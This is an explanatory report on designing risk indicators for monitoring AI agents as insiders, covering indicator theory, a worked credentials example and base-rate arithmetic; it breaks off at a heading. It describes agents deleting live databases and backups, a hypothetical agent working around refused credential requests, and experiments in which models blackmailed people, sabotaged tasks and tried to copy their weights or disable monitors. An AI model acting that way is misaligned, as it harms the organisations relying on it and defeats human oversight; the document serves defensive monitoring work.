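# Designing risk indicators for AI agents, human-agent interaction and multi-actor patterns

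## Why insider-risk indicators are being applied to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps using tools such as files, code, browsers or messages. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent built on the same language model can search a company's records, write a program, run it and email the result to a customer, often without a person approving the steps in between. Agents need accounts and permissions to do this, so organisations now give them access that they would otherwise give to an employee.

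A potential risk indicator, or "indicator", is a measurable pattern that is more common where harm is developing than where it is not. It usually combines several observables, which are single facts that a log can capture at one moment. The term comes from security programmes that try to identify employees who may leak, steal or sabotage before they do so. Applying indicators to AI agents is a recent idea, based on an analogy between an agent and a trusted employee. The analogy works well only in some respects, so a designer who copies all the human indicators will end up with several that cannot work.

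### Where the term comes from

US government departments run insider-threat programmes, which look for harm by people who already have legitimate access. The Department of Commerce describes potential risk indicators as warning signs covering a wide range of "individual predispositions, stressors, choices, actions, and behaviors". Some indicate that a person is vulnerable, and others that a serious threat is imminent.

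The department sorts insider-risk indicators into eleven categories. The first is access, because the department reasons that a person without access is not an insider. Access includes training and knowledge of the organisation as well as entry to buildings and networks. Technical activity includes altering or deleting records without authority, moving protected information through unapproved technology, and disabling software. Security and compliance incidents include misusing credentials, handling information carelessly after a warning, and suspicious access outside working hours. The department treats compliance failures as a concern whether or not the person meant them. The other eight categories concern the person's job performance, finances, substance abuse, personal conduct, crime, outside activities, foreign ties and allegiance to the United States.

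The Marine Corps' job aid *Insider Threat* covers the same subject. It has nine categories and more concrete entries, such as sending an unusual volume of data to a USB device, tampering with record-keeping data, and switching off a firewall.

Both documents warn that showing an indicator does not make someone a threat. Commerce adds that most insider risks exhibit at least one, but plenty of harmless employees also have debts or a bad performance review. The evidence behind the lists is also thin. Paul Martin, a former head of the UK's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute are sympathetic to the approach, but in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) they concede that many personnel-security practices have little empirical support and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors of insider risk. The indicators being borrowed for AI agents are therefore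 still unsettled for human insiders.

### The argument that agents are insiders

The fullest case for applying insider-risk indicators to AI agents is *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The memorandum starts from the US National Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition of an insider threat as the danger that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. It reduces this definition to two elements, neither of which requires a human or a motive. The insider has authorised access to something valuable, and the insider takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not.

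AI systems already have access to sensitive government networks and data. The US Department of War now runs AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users. Personnel can build their own agents on the platform and let them work on the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Pistillo and colleagues rely mostly on experiments for evidence of damaging actions. In research settings, models have reported information without telling their operators, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. Some have also sought restricted tools or tried to disable the systems that monitored them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in a controlled adversarial test may not recur in deployment, and other researchers doubt the tests themselves. In *Lessons from a Chimp*,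 Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that nobody intended, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to show that apes could learn language. They argue that scheming research is repeating some of the methodological errors of the ape studies, but they do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

An agent can meet the "unwittingly" half of the definition without scheming. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. During a routine task, an agent found that its credentials did not match and deleted the company's live database and every backup to get around the problem. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user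 to confirm. An administrator who did the same by mistake would count as an unwitting insider.

Pistillo and colleagues show that AI agents fit the definition of an insider, but not that agents go wrong in the same ways as people, at the same rates, or with the same warning signs. Their conclusion that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose is therefore too strong. The difference matters because indicators are useful only if they match the warning signs that agents actually give.

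The claim that existing rules leave a gap is better supported. Most insider-risk policies define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so a programme built on them may not cover agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* notes that the new AI material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive and leaves out AI's wider role in insider incidents. Several practitioners quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* consider machine identities and agents the more urgent problem.

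CISA and the National Security Agency published separate guidance on agents in May 2026. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* summarises its core instruction as knowing exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access. Kovalsky works for a security vendor, Netskope, and so has an interest in the matter, but he makes the useful technical point that the continuous checks in many secure networks reassess human signals such as location and device, and do not register what an agent does with access it already has.

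### How human and AI insiders compare

Martin and Mercer give a more detailed comparison. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". They use case histories of human insiders to identify five characteristics on which individuals differ: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing and access. They then add vulnerability, physicality and accountability.

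| Dimension | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Acts deliberately or unwittingly | "Intent" may lie in the design or the prompt, follow implicitly from a goal, or emerge unplanned |
| External influence | Acts alone, or under the direction or coercion of an outsider such as a hostile state | Outsiders can manipulate or direct it too |
| Covertness | Capable, deliberate insiders hide what they do | May be harder to detect, because it is faster and its behaviour is strange to people |
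| Timing | Most become insiders after joining | The tendency may predate deployment, or follow from new data, edited prompts or interference |
| Access | Tends to grow, as old permissions stay in place | Usually covers more data from the start, and may grow through persuasion or attack |
| Vulnerability | Psychological and emotional weaknesses, which psychologists have studied at length | Open to manipulation through mechanisms that researchers understand less well |
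| Physicality | Can act directly on objects | Mostly acts through other systems, though robots and drones are narrowing the gap |
| Accountability | Can face legal penalties, at least in theory | No agreement on who or what answers for the harm |

The timing row has the clearest consequence for monitoring. If a reliable agent can change after deployment because well-meaning developers keep editing its prompts, checking it at purchase is not enough.

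Intentionality is the hardest concept to apply to AI agents. Martin and Mercer argue that a language model's misleading answers do not reveal deceitful intent, because such models lack consciousness in the human sense. But they also say that covertness implies some deception and that deception implies some intentionality, which makes their table hard to fill in for a machine. An indicator can avoid this problem by measuring mismatches between what an agent reported to its operator and what it did, whatever caused them.

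### What carries over, what does not, and what is new

Indicators covering access, technical activity and rule violations apply to AI agents with little change, because they describe what happens to a system. A deleted audit record is the same event whether a person or an agent deleted it. An agent that requests files outside its scope (the actions, data and systems that its task and permissions allow) resembles an employee who seeks information without a need to know. Some indicators still need rewriting. Both official lists include access at odd hours, which means little for software designed to run all night. Agents will also more often transfer data to an outside server than to a USB device.

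The financial and personal categories do not apply to AI agents. An agent has no debts, divorce, drinking problem or foreign passport, which in people serve as clues to motive or susceptibility to pressure. Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual pre-employment checks maps directly onto an AI system, but they offer looser parallels. A model card, the document that sets out a model's purpose and test results, can stand in for a CV. The place where developers built the model is a little like nationality, and corrupted training data is a little like bad company. These are sensible things to ask about before buying a system, but they are less useful as indicators because they barely change from day to day and so cannot show that harm is developing in a particular deployment.

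Job performance indicators apply only partly to AI agents. An organisation can easily measure a fall in an agent's success rate. But the Department of Commerce regards a demotion or poor review as a security concern when it also involves grievance, conflict or unexpected duress, and a run of failed tasks is not a good reason to infer that an agent has a grievance.

Agents also create problems that indicator lists for human insiders did not need to cover. A company can run many copies of one model at once, all with the same flaws. Insider-risk programmes often compare an employee with colleagues in similar jobs, but this comparison is much less useful when the colleagues are copies of the same model. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems operating outside human control. They point out that one vendor's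 agent may work inside hundreds of client organisations, so a fault reaches every client, but no single client can see the pattern.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes agents as combining an insider's broad access with an outsider's ability to act at scale, which could overwhelm insider-security methods that depend on human labour. Nitin Pillai, chief technology officer of the security company Appgate, raised a related concern about speed at an event covered in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. He said that staff who investigate an alert and then intervene manually may be too late to prevent the theft. Appgate is developing an automated kill switch, so Pillai has a commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable. He also complained that many agents lack their own identities. When an agent works under a user's credentials,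 its actions are recorded in that user's name, and an analyst may investigate the wrong party.

A developer can replace an agent's underlying model overnight while the agent's name, account and permissions stay the same, which has no parallel in human employment. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may introduce new risks if the organisation examines it less closely than the original. Replacing the model also makes the indicator's baseline less reliable, because the baseline measures how often a behaviour occurred in comparable, normal activity under the old model.

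Defenders have an advantage with AI agents because they can test them far more than employees would tolerate. Martin and Mercer note that language models can be tested endlessly, and an organisation can run many automated trials on an agent in a short time.

### Whether to monitor agents as if they were people

Practitioners disagree about how far to take the comparison between AI agents and human insiders in daily monitoring, and Bollinger and colleagues recorded both views. A software engineer who had built AI products told them that trying to tell agents from people by their technical traces is futile, since both use the same devices, channels and interfaces. The engineer advised treating agents as human actors and applying existing security practices for human threats.

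*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the human-insider analogy "precise". It argues that the most dangerous human insider is someone who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, passes its audits, and misbehaves only in situations the audits never covered. An agent with a subtly wrong goal would, it argues, behave the same way, and no test before deployment could catch it. The claim about testing is true by definition, because the category includes only agents that behave correctly under evaluation. It is therefore not evidence of how common such agents are, but it is still a fair reason to keep monitoring after deployment.

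An experienced open-source investigator, however, told Bollinger and colleagues that the analogy was "more restrictive than helpful". An analyst can reason about an unfamiliar group of human attackers from their finances, legal exposure, ideology and bureaucracy, but has none of that context for a rogue AI system. Bollinger and colleagues find the objection most persuasive for an agent that has escaped its operators, and less so for one working inside an institution, where investigators know its stated objective and permissions.

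Other interviewees rejected motive as a basis for detection; one said that nobody can detect goals, only behaviour. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise attributes the insider risk from agents to their autonomy rather than to anything like human intent. Language adds to the difficulty, because even experts slip into describing AI systems as if they had intentions, which assumes the understanding or agency that is in dispute (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

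The engineer wants to use the same monitoring practices for agents as for people, while the sceptics object to reading greed, resentment or loyalty into the results. An organisation can resolve much of this disagreement by adopting the practices without attributing those motives to agents. Martin and Mercer come close to this position when they defend "the right kind of anthropomorphism", which supplies hypotheses that someone must then test.

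Alert thresholds set for people do not fit agents. An alert tuned to how many files a person opens in a day will go off constantly for software that opens thousands. Motive also still matters for deciding which harms to prepare for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the risks from scheming may never materialise if an agent has no motivation.

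The same work gives a good reason to monitor more than the agent. Its researchers checked an example safety analysis, the RobotCorp case, against insider-risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The analysis had missed two risks in which people as well as software play a part in the harm: an AI system that exerts a malign influence on employees, and one that opens the company's systems to an outside attacker.

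An organisation therefore has four things to observe. The first is the agent, through what it accesses, changes and reports. The second is the agent together with the person working with it. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an agent's output less critically as it proves useful, so trouble may be visible in the person's behaviour before it is visible in the agent's. The third is the organisation and its controls. PocketOS's agent had standing permission to delete, and FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a US defence bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations had little or no visibility into what their agents were doing. The fourth is groups of agents, people and organisations. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an attacker who compromises one agent in such a group may be able to extend that influence to the others.

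## How an indicator differs from a point-in-time observable

Agents, the people who work with them, an organisation's controls and groups of actors all leave traces in logs, but each log entry describes a single event. An organisation has to process an entry in several steps to turn it into a useful warning. Security teams often skip some of these steps and call any suspicious event an indicator, which is one reason their indicator lists produce so many false alarms.

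### From a log entry to a detector

Suppose a server logs that the account "agent-12" read a file of database credentials at 10:14, and that the server allowed it. The log entry is a record, and the observable is the fact an analyst takes from it, that agent 12 opened a credentials file at 10:14. If the agent had been using an employee's account, the record would still be accurate, but the analyst may wrongly conclude that the employee opened the file.

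An indicator combines observables into a pattern, such as an agent repeatedly seeking credentials that its tasks do not need. A detector is a rule or program that looks for this pattern in the data the organisation has. One indicator can have several detectors, for example one that reads server logs and another that reads the agent's own list of its actions. It can also have none, if no system logs the necessary facts.

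*Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) gives a working search for possible theft of intellectual property by employees. The search finds log messages showing that someone disabled a user account, which usually happens when an employee leaves. It then converts each account name into an email address and lists every message larger than 50,000 bytes sent from that address to recipients outside the company in the last 30 days.

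The observables here are account closures and emails, and the indicator behind the search is that a departing employee sends out large amounts of material. The search detects this only roughly. It will miss an employee who copies the customer list to a USB drive, and it will flag one who emails a photograph to a friend, since many ordinary attachments exceed 50,000 bytes. Because it starts from disabled accounts, it will also tend to find a theft only after the employee has left.

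### Why a trait shared by offenders is not yet an indicator

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, distinguishes four things that insider-risk teams tend to confuse:

- A case-study behaviour is something that one known offender did.
- A characteristic is a pattern that recurs across many known offenders.
- An indicator is a characteristic that also distinguishes those offenders from the rest of the workforce.
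- A detector describes how to observe an indicator with the sensors and data that a programme really has.

Comparing offenders with the rest of the workforce matters most. An analyst reading dozens of case files might find that many offenders drank heavily or were narcissistic, but MITRE points out that both traits are so common in the general population that neither helps to find an insider. Technical behaviour has the same problem, since an employee sending secrets to a competitor does much the same things as one sending documents to a client. An analyst cannot see this from case files alone, because they cover only offenders.

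To judge whether a behaviour is a warning sign of data theft, an analyst needs to know how common it is among all employees, as well as among known thieves. Suppose that 40 of 50 known data thieves (80%) had emailed files to a private address. If only 2% of all employees do the same, finding the behaviour in an employee's records makes it much more likely that the employee is a thief. If 80% of all employees do it, the finding doesn't change that likelihood.

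MITRE says that most practitioners who think they are working with indicators are actually working with behaviours from case studies, and occasionally with characteristics, so their organisations end up "chasing the last insider". MITRE has its own research method to promote, but the claim is consistent with Martin and Mercer's admission that practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors.

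The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. The PocketOS agent encountered a credential mismatch before it deleted the company's database. After reading about the incident, a security team might set an alarm for every credential mismatch, but that rule would be based on one case study. If the team collected 20 similar incidents and found a mismatch in 15, it would have a characteristic. It would still need to count how often mismatches occur in runs that end harmlessly. They could well occur constantly in those runs, since expired passwords and mistyped settings are routine in computing.

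With agents, the harmless cases for this comparison are easier to collect, because an organisation can log thousands of harmless runs in a week without questionnaires or personnel files. A large collection of harmful cases is harder to obtain. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to stopping it. For now, many proposed indicators for agents are therefore characteristics or informed guesses, and an organisation should label them as such.

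An organisation may have no way to detect even a well-supported indicator. MITRE has identified some indicators that programmes cannot practically observe without engaging with the employee. With agents, the obstacle is more often a missing log field. For example, an organisation cannot tell whether an agent needed the credentials it requested if the logs do not show which task the agent was working on.

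### An older model, and conflicts over the words

The idea of deriving indicators from simpler facts predates the current interest in AI agents. Greitzer and Frincke (2010), in *Combining Traditional Cyber Security Audit Data with Psychosocial Data*, proposed predicting insider crimes by combining computer logs with information about employees' psychology and circumstances. Greitzer and Hohimer (2011), in *Modeling Human Behavior to Anticipate Insider Attacks*, wanted to predict attacks because existing practice was forensic and left analysts to correlate an overwhelming amount of data themselves. A predictive system would do some of this work and direct analysts' attention to high-risk behaviour.

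DTEX (2024), a vendor of insider-risk software, presents the model as a series of layers. Software turns observations, such as file sizes, authorisation attempts and websites visited, into indicators. These include data harvesting, policy violations and attempts to access privileged data. An analyst or another program then assesses the indicators for behavioural risk.

Some examples do not fit the layers neatly. "Frequency of access" is listed as an observation although it is already a count over time, and "disgruntled employee" is listed as an indicator although it is a judgement about someone's state of mind. The model is still a useful complement to MITRE's categories. A designer has to assemble a pattern from raw data, as Greitzer and his colleagues describe, and find out whether it separates risky cases from harmless ones, as MITRE describes.

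Greitzer and Frincke also discuss how the errors of a predictive system differ from those of a detection system. A prediction that someone may steal a file is harder to check than a claim that someone already has, which is true or false when the analyst makes it. A manager who intervenes may prevent the theft that would have proved the prediction right.

Cybersecurity uses the word "indicator" differently. Many organisations exchange information about attacks in a format called STIX, which the standards body OASIS maintains. *STIX Version 2.1* (2021) describes cyber-observables as "observed facts about a network or host", which is close to the meaning of "observable" used here. A STIX indicator, however, contains a pattern that software can use to detect suspicious or malicious activity. It must have a date from which it is valid, and it may have an expiry date. OASIS's example detects the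 Poison Ivy malware by matching a single file's hash, a short string that identifies the file.

MITRE would call most of that a detector. An earlier version, OASIS's *STIX Version 1.2.1. Part 4* (2016), is a little closer to the insider-risk meaning because it defines an indicator as a mapping between an observable pattern and an adversary's way of operating. Neither version requires comparing the pattern with harmless activity. That comparison matters a great deal when the pattern is an action that normal users and agents perform all day, but hardly matters for a malware hash, because a harmless file will almost never have the same hash.

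Writers on insider risk also use "indicator" loosely. Theis (2020), in *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, lists bankruptcy and an announced resignation as potential risk indicators, though each is a single fact with a date. CISA's *Detecting and Identifying Insider Threats* avoids the problem by referring to "observable, concerning behaviors", where "observable" only means that somebody can notice them. A team that combines lists from these sources should check whether each entry is an indicator or a point-in-time observable before giving it any weight.

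### An indicator as a function

A simple formula shows what an indicator needs besides observables:

I(t) = f(O, B, C)

Here I(t) is the indicator's value at time t, which may be a yes or no or a score. O is the set of observables recorded, with their times, in a window ending at t. B is the baseline for the behaviour. C is the context, which includes the agent's assigned task, permissions and any recent instructions. The function f combines O, B and C. It might divide the number of refused requests by the number expected, or check whether two events happened in a particular order.

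Unlike an indicator, a point-in-time observable describes a single moment, such as "Agent 12 opened a credentials file", without considering how often agents open such files or why. An analyst who treats the event as suspicious is assuming something about both, but has not written the assumption down or checked it.

A one-hour window will miss an agent that copies a few records every day for a month. A one-year window will catch it, but will also mix together different tasks, permissions and model versions. The window and the baseline should normally restart when the model is replaced, because the change can make the old baseline unreliable. The expiry date in STIX is also useful here. It sets how long the organisation should use the rule before reviewing it, whereas the window sets how much past activity the rule covers.

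Context also has to come from a source other than the agent. If the only record of an agent's task is the agent's own summary, a faulty or hijacked agent can write one that makes its actions look normal. A work ticket or a log of the user's original instruction is a better source.

### What a snapshot misses

Many of the warning signs that Bollinger and colleagues consider most important, such as behaviour drift and gradual resource accumulation, are "properties of trajectories rather than states". They recommend setting a baseline at deployment and tracking departures from it more or less continuously, much as public-health agencies track a disease. A single audit can easily miss five kinds of pattern.

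Suppose an agent reads 40 files per task in its first week, then 60, 90 and 140 in the next three. If the alert limit is 200, no daily check will flag it. An analyst who plots all four weeks will see that the number of files read per task has more than tripled and will probably cross the limit soon. The trend may have a harmless explanation, such as larger tasks, but the analyst now knows to investigate it.

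Whether an agent could have leaked a file can depend on the order of its actions. An agent that reads a confidential file and then connects to an outside server could have sent the file there. If it closed the connection before reading the file, it could not have sent the file over that connection. A count of file reads and outside connections is the same in both cases.

Osterritter describes a human case in which the order of events also mattered. A computer engineer took medical leave, downloaded company documents from abroad and accepted a job with a foreign firm. After returning to work, the engineer asked for access to information on future products and downloaded more than 200 technical documents outside the scope of their role. The request for product information would be unremarkable after a period of leave if the engineer had not just joined another company.

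**Persistence after refusal.** Most refused requests are mistakes, so a single refusal is less informative than what the agent does next. An agent that is refused a file may report the problem, continue without the file, or try to reach it through another account. Analysts need to separate this last response from automatic retries, because ordinary software often repeats a failed request several times within seconds. Ten identical requests in one second probably come from a retry setting, while three requests by three different routes suggest that the agent is working around the refusal.

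Steps that are each acceptable may **accumulate** into an unacceptable total. In another of Osterritter's cases, a research scientist downloaded 38,000 documents containing trade secrets before joining a competitor, and the information was worth $400 million. Any one download could have been part of the job. An agent can accumulate permissions in the same way if each new task adds one and nobody removes the old ones.

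**Change after an intervention.** An analyst can see this only by comparing behaviour before and after a warning, a new restriction or a corrected instruction. Osterritter also recounts a theft from a financial firm in which the organisation confronted an employee over unusual file transfers, and the employee tried to erase several hard drives and have an accomplice dispose of them. An analyst might narrow an agent's permissions and see whether the unwanted requests stop, continue or move to a different tool. If they stop, the result is encouraging but ambiguous, because the activity may have moved to a system that nobody is logging.

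Patterns in technical records are especially important for agents. Theis reports that behavioural observables appeared before technical ones in Carnegie Mellon's collection of insider cases, and warns that an organisation relying on technical indicators alone may detect an incident too late to prevent it. An agent has no debts or absences to observe, so an organisation that wants an early warning from the agent itself has to look at the order in which technical events occur and how they accumulate.

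### Indicators of compromise and indicators of behaviour

An indicator of compromise is a specific trace showing that someone has attacked a system, such as the hash of a known malicious file like Poison Ivy, or an internet address that attackers have used before. A detector compares what it finds with a list of known traces and needs no information about the user's task.

This method fails when an agent does harm with legitimate tools. Bollinger and colleagues illustrate this with ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Its early stages cover reconnaissance, acquiring resources and gaining initial access. An agent that an organisation has deployed itself can skip all three, because it already has an account and permission to use the tools. It leaves no malicious code or signs of a break-in for a list-based detector to match.

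An indicator of behaviour is a pattern of actions that an analyst judges by whether it fits the assigned task and context. The analyst asks whether authorised actions are, in Bollinger and colleagues' words, "proportionate and appropriate for the assigned task". Reading 5,000 customer records is proportionate for an agent moving a customer database but excessive for an agent correcting one customer's postal address.

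Indicators of behaviour need much more information than indicators of compromise, and they are easier to get wrong. Some practitioners interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that generic anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, and that human-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better. But one interviewee noted that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves no shared signature to list. An organisation should therefore keep its indicators of compromise, which remain good at catching outsiders who use familiar methods to attack or hijack an agent, and add indicators of behaviour for harm that involves no intrusion. Bollinger and colleagues based their behavioural framework on reasoning and interviews with three experts, and it had not been tested empirically when they published it in June 2026.

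### The probability of a behaviour in context

Bollinger and colleagues give indicators of behaviour a mathematical form with an expression that they take from Voudouris and colleagues' *Measuring what AI systems might do* (2026):

p(v | π, θ)

Voudouris and colleagues treat an AI system's capabilities as dispositions, which only appear in certain conditions, much as a glass's fragility only shows when something strikes it. They consider the probability of a behaviour v, given an observable context π and the system's hidden properties θ. In their original setting, a researcher keeps the system the same, so that θ is fixed, then changes π, for instance by making a task harder or removing signs of supervision, and measures how the probability of v changes.

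In the adapted version, a defender watches a live system. The hidden properties θ include whatever the system is really optimising for, π is the working environment, and v is an anomalous action that should raise an alert. In an example from Bollinger and colleagues, a backup that copies data during business hours is normal, but the same authorised action at 03:00 to an external server deserves an alert. The external server is the stronger reason for the alert, since all three experts who reviewed the framework doubted that timing was a reliable sign.

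A defender who sees an unusual backup knows v and π and wants to infer θ, but the adapted expression starts from θ and gives the probability of v. When Bollinger and colleagues say that the 03:00 backup produces "a high threat probability", they switch from the probability of v to the probability of θ without explaining how. A behaviour that is likely in a faulty agent may be just as likely in a sound one, and inferring θ from v also requires an estimate of how common faulty agents are.

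Live monitoring also lacks the controls of an experiment. The developer may update the model or its prompts, which changes θ, while the tasks change every hour, which changes π. A rise in unusual behaviour could come from either change.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs different internal models of the world that an AI system might hold and that would all produce the same observed behaviour. After a change in the environment, one of these models can imply the strongest possible preference for a given decision, and another the strongest possible preference against it. Without further assumptions, a clean record in familiar conditions therefore does not establish what an agent will do in new ones. An indicator should describe actions and contexts, and an analyst should treat any conclusion about θ as a hypothesis.

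The expression still helps a designer choose what to monitor. The designer can ask in which contexts a sound agent and a faulty one would behave differently, and look for indicators there. In a context where both would behave the same way, an analyst cannot tell from the behavior which kind of agent is running.

### Two agents and a credentials file

Suppose an organisation runs two agents over the same three days. Agent A's only assignment is to move a customer database to a new server. Agent B has several small office tasks. On the third day both agents open a file of database credentials.

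| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned work | Move a customer database | Format a sales report, summarise meeting notes, correct a web page |
| Attempts to obtain credentials | One | Four, spread over all three tasks |
| Refusals | None | Three |
| Do the tasks require credentials? | Yes | No |
| Last relevant log entry | Credentials file opened | Credentials file opened |

The last row contains the same observable for both agents, so an alarm on it would flag both. If the organisation switched the alarm off because migrations kept triggering it, neither agent would be flagged.

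Agent A cannot proceed with the migration without the database password, so a sound agent and a faulty one would both open the file. In the notation above, p(v | π, θ) is close to 1 for every θ, so opening the file gives no reason to suspect the agent, though it does not prove that the agent is safe.

Agent B first asked for the payroll system's password while formatting a sales report, and the system refused. While summarising meeting notes, it tried to open a colleague's key file and was refused again. On the third task, it asked for the database password, was refused, and found a readable copy in a backup folder. Across the three tasks, the agent kept seeking credentials after being refused and then switched to another way of getting them. A sound agent has little reason to do this on any of these tasks, and nothing in the context obviously explains it.

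Comparing agent B with a baseline shows how unusual its behaviour is. If comparable agents doing office work average one refused request for credentials every 30 days, the organisation should expect 0.1 refusals in three days. Agent B had three, or 30 times as many. This does not mean that agent B is 30 times more likely to cause harm, and the organisation would need data on harmful cases to estimate that likelihood.

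A workable detector might raise an alert when an agent has at least three refused credential requests in seven days, across at least two tasks that do not require credentials. It would need an access log, a record of the task behind each request, and a list of the tasks that require credentials. Without the task record, it would have to count all refusals together, and an agent on a badly configured migration would look much like agent B.

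Several innocent explanations remain. A faulty template might make agent B load credentials at the start of every task, or an out-of-date manual might list payroll data as required for the report. An attacker could also have hidden instructions in a document the agent read, in which case the agent is dangerous but its developer's design may not be the cause. The alert should therefore lead to an investigation. In the meantime, the organisation can remove the readable copy and change the exposed password, since both steps take little effort and are worthwhile under any of these explanations.

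The investigator can regain some of the control that live monitoring lacks by running the same version of agent B on copies of the three tasks in an isolated environment, which keeps θ roughly fixed. Changing one part of π at a time, such as the template, the manual or the suspect document, may show which part produces the requests. If the requests stop when the template is corrected, the template is the likely cause. If they continue whichever part is changed, the model itself becomes a more plausible cause.

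### When a single observable is enough

Waiting for a pattern is sometimes a mistake. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in which a coding agent was given a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which customers depend on. The service was down for 13 hours. The agent had legitimate access, and the deletion triggered no standard security alarm.

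A detector that triggered only on a second deletion would have been useless. CISA reports that malicious acts by human insiders usually follow a deliberate decision, which often leaves time to notice warning signs. But an agent can go from ordinary work to a destructive command within a single task, so there may be no earlier pattern to find.

A single observable can justify action if it has almost no innocent explanation, as with the hash of a known piece of malware. It can also justify action if the possible harm is so large and hard to reverse that acting on a false alarm would do far less harm than waiting for more evidence. An unauthorised deletion of live data justifies action mainly for the second reason. The agent may have misunderstood its task, but the organisation should stop it before investigating. The same reason applies when an agent switches off an audit log, because this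 leaves later indicators without the records they rely on.

Context still matters in these cases. Agents routinely delete test environments, so people would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every deletion. The rule has to establish whether the target is a live system and whether someone authorised the deletion for this task. Software can check both instantly if the organisation keeps lists of live systems and authorised deletions.

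The timing of the observable matters even more. A completed deletion is a lagging indicator, because the harm has already happened. The request to delete comes slightly earlier, and a system can prevent the loss by holding the request until a person approves it, a step PocketOS lacked.

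## Calculating how much an indicator tells you

To work out the chance that an agent like agent B is dangerous, an organisation needs to know how common dangerous agents are and how often dangerous and harmless agents each show agent B's pattern of refused requests.

### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines four quantities:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly risky before anyone consults an indicator.
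- The detection rate is the share of risky cases in which the indicator fires.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it fires.
- The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, or how many times more often the indicator fires in risky cases than in harmless ones.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company counts its cases in agent-weeks, each of which is one agent running for one week. Harm is developing in 1 agent-week in 1,000. An indicator fires in 90% of these risky weeks and in 2% of harmless ones. Over 100,000 agent-weeks, the company should expect these results:

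| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator fires | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Indicator stays silent | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are true, or about 4.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table if the company works in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds before the alarm are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 2% = 45, so the odds after it are 45 to 999. Converting back to a probability gives 45 ÷ (45 + 999), which is again 4.3%. Danger is 43 times more likely after an alarm than before it, but about 96% of alarms are false.

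People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge an alarm. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated the effect for intrusion detection software. He assumed a small site that produced a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that each left traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 98% of them would be false. The exact figures depend on Axelsson's assumptions, but the same problem arises whenever harmless records vastly outnumber harmful ones.

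Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector more than the detection rate does. In the invented example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are true only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% would increase it to 8.3%.

The base rate is usually the least certain input. If 1 in 100 agent-weeks were risky, the same alarm would mean a 31% chance of danger, and if 1 in 10,000 were, about 0.4%. An organisation that is unsure of the base rate should calculate this chance for a range of values.

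A company may also get better estimates by asking for counts. Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, asked human-resources experts how often employees show behaviours such as severe stress. The experts first answered with probabilities, which looked too high. They appeared to do better when asked how many cases they would see each year among 4,000 employees. A company with 500 agents could ask its engineers how many risky agent-weeks they would expect in a year. If 1 in 1,000 agent-weeks were risky, the answer would be 26 out of 26,000.

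The detection rate can be just as uncertain, because organisations estimate it from harmful cases and most have few of them. If an indicator fired in 9 of 10 known harmful runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

All the rates must also use the same unit. A 2% false-positive rate per agent-week gives a company with 500 agents about ten false alarms a week. But if the detector checks each agent every hour and 2% of those checks are false alarms, about 97% of harmless agent-weeks will contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent. A vendor who advertises a 2% false-positive rate should therefore state the unit, such as per check or per agent-week.

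### When a second indicator fires

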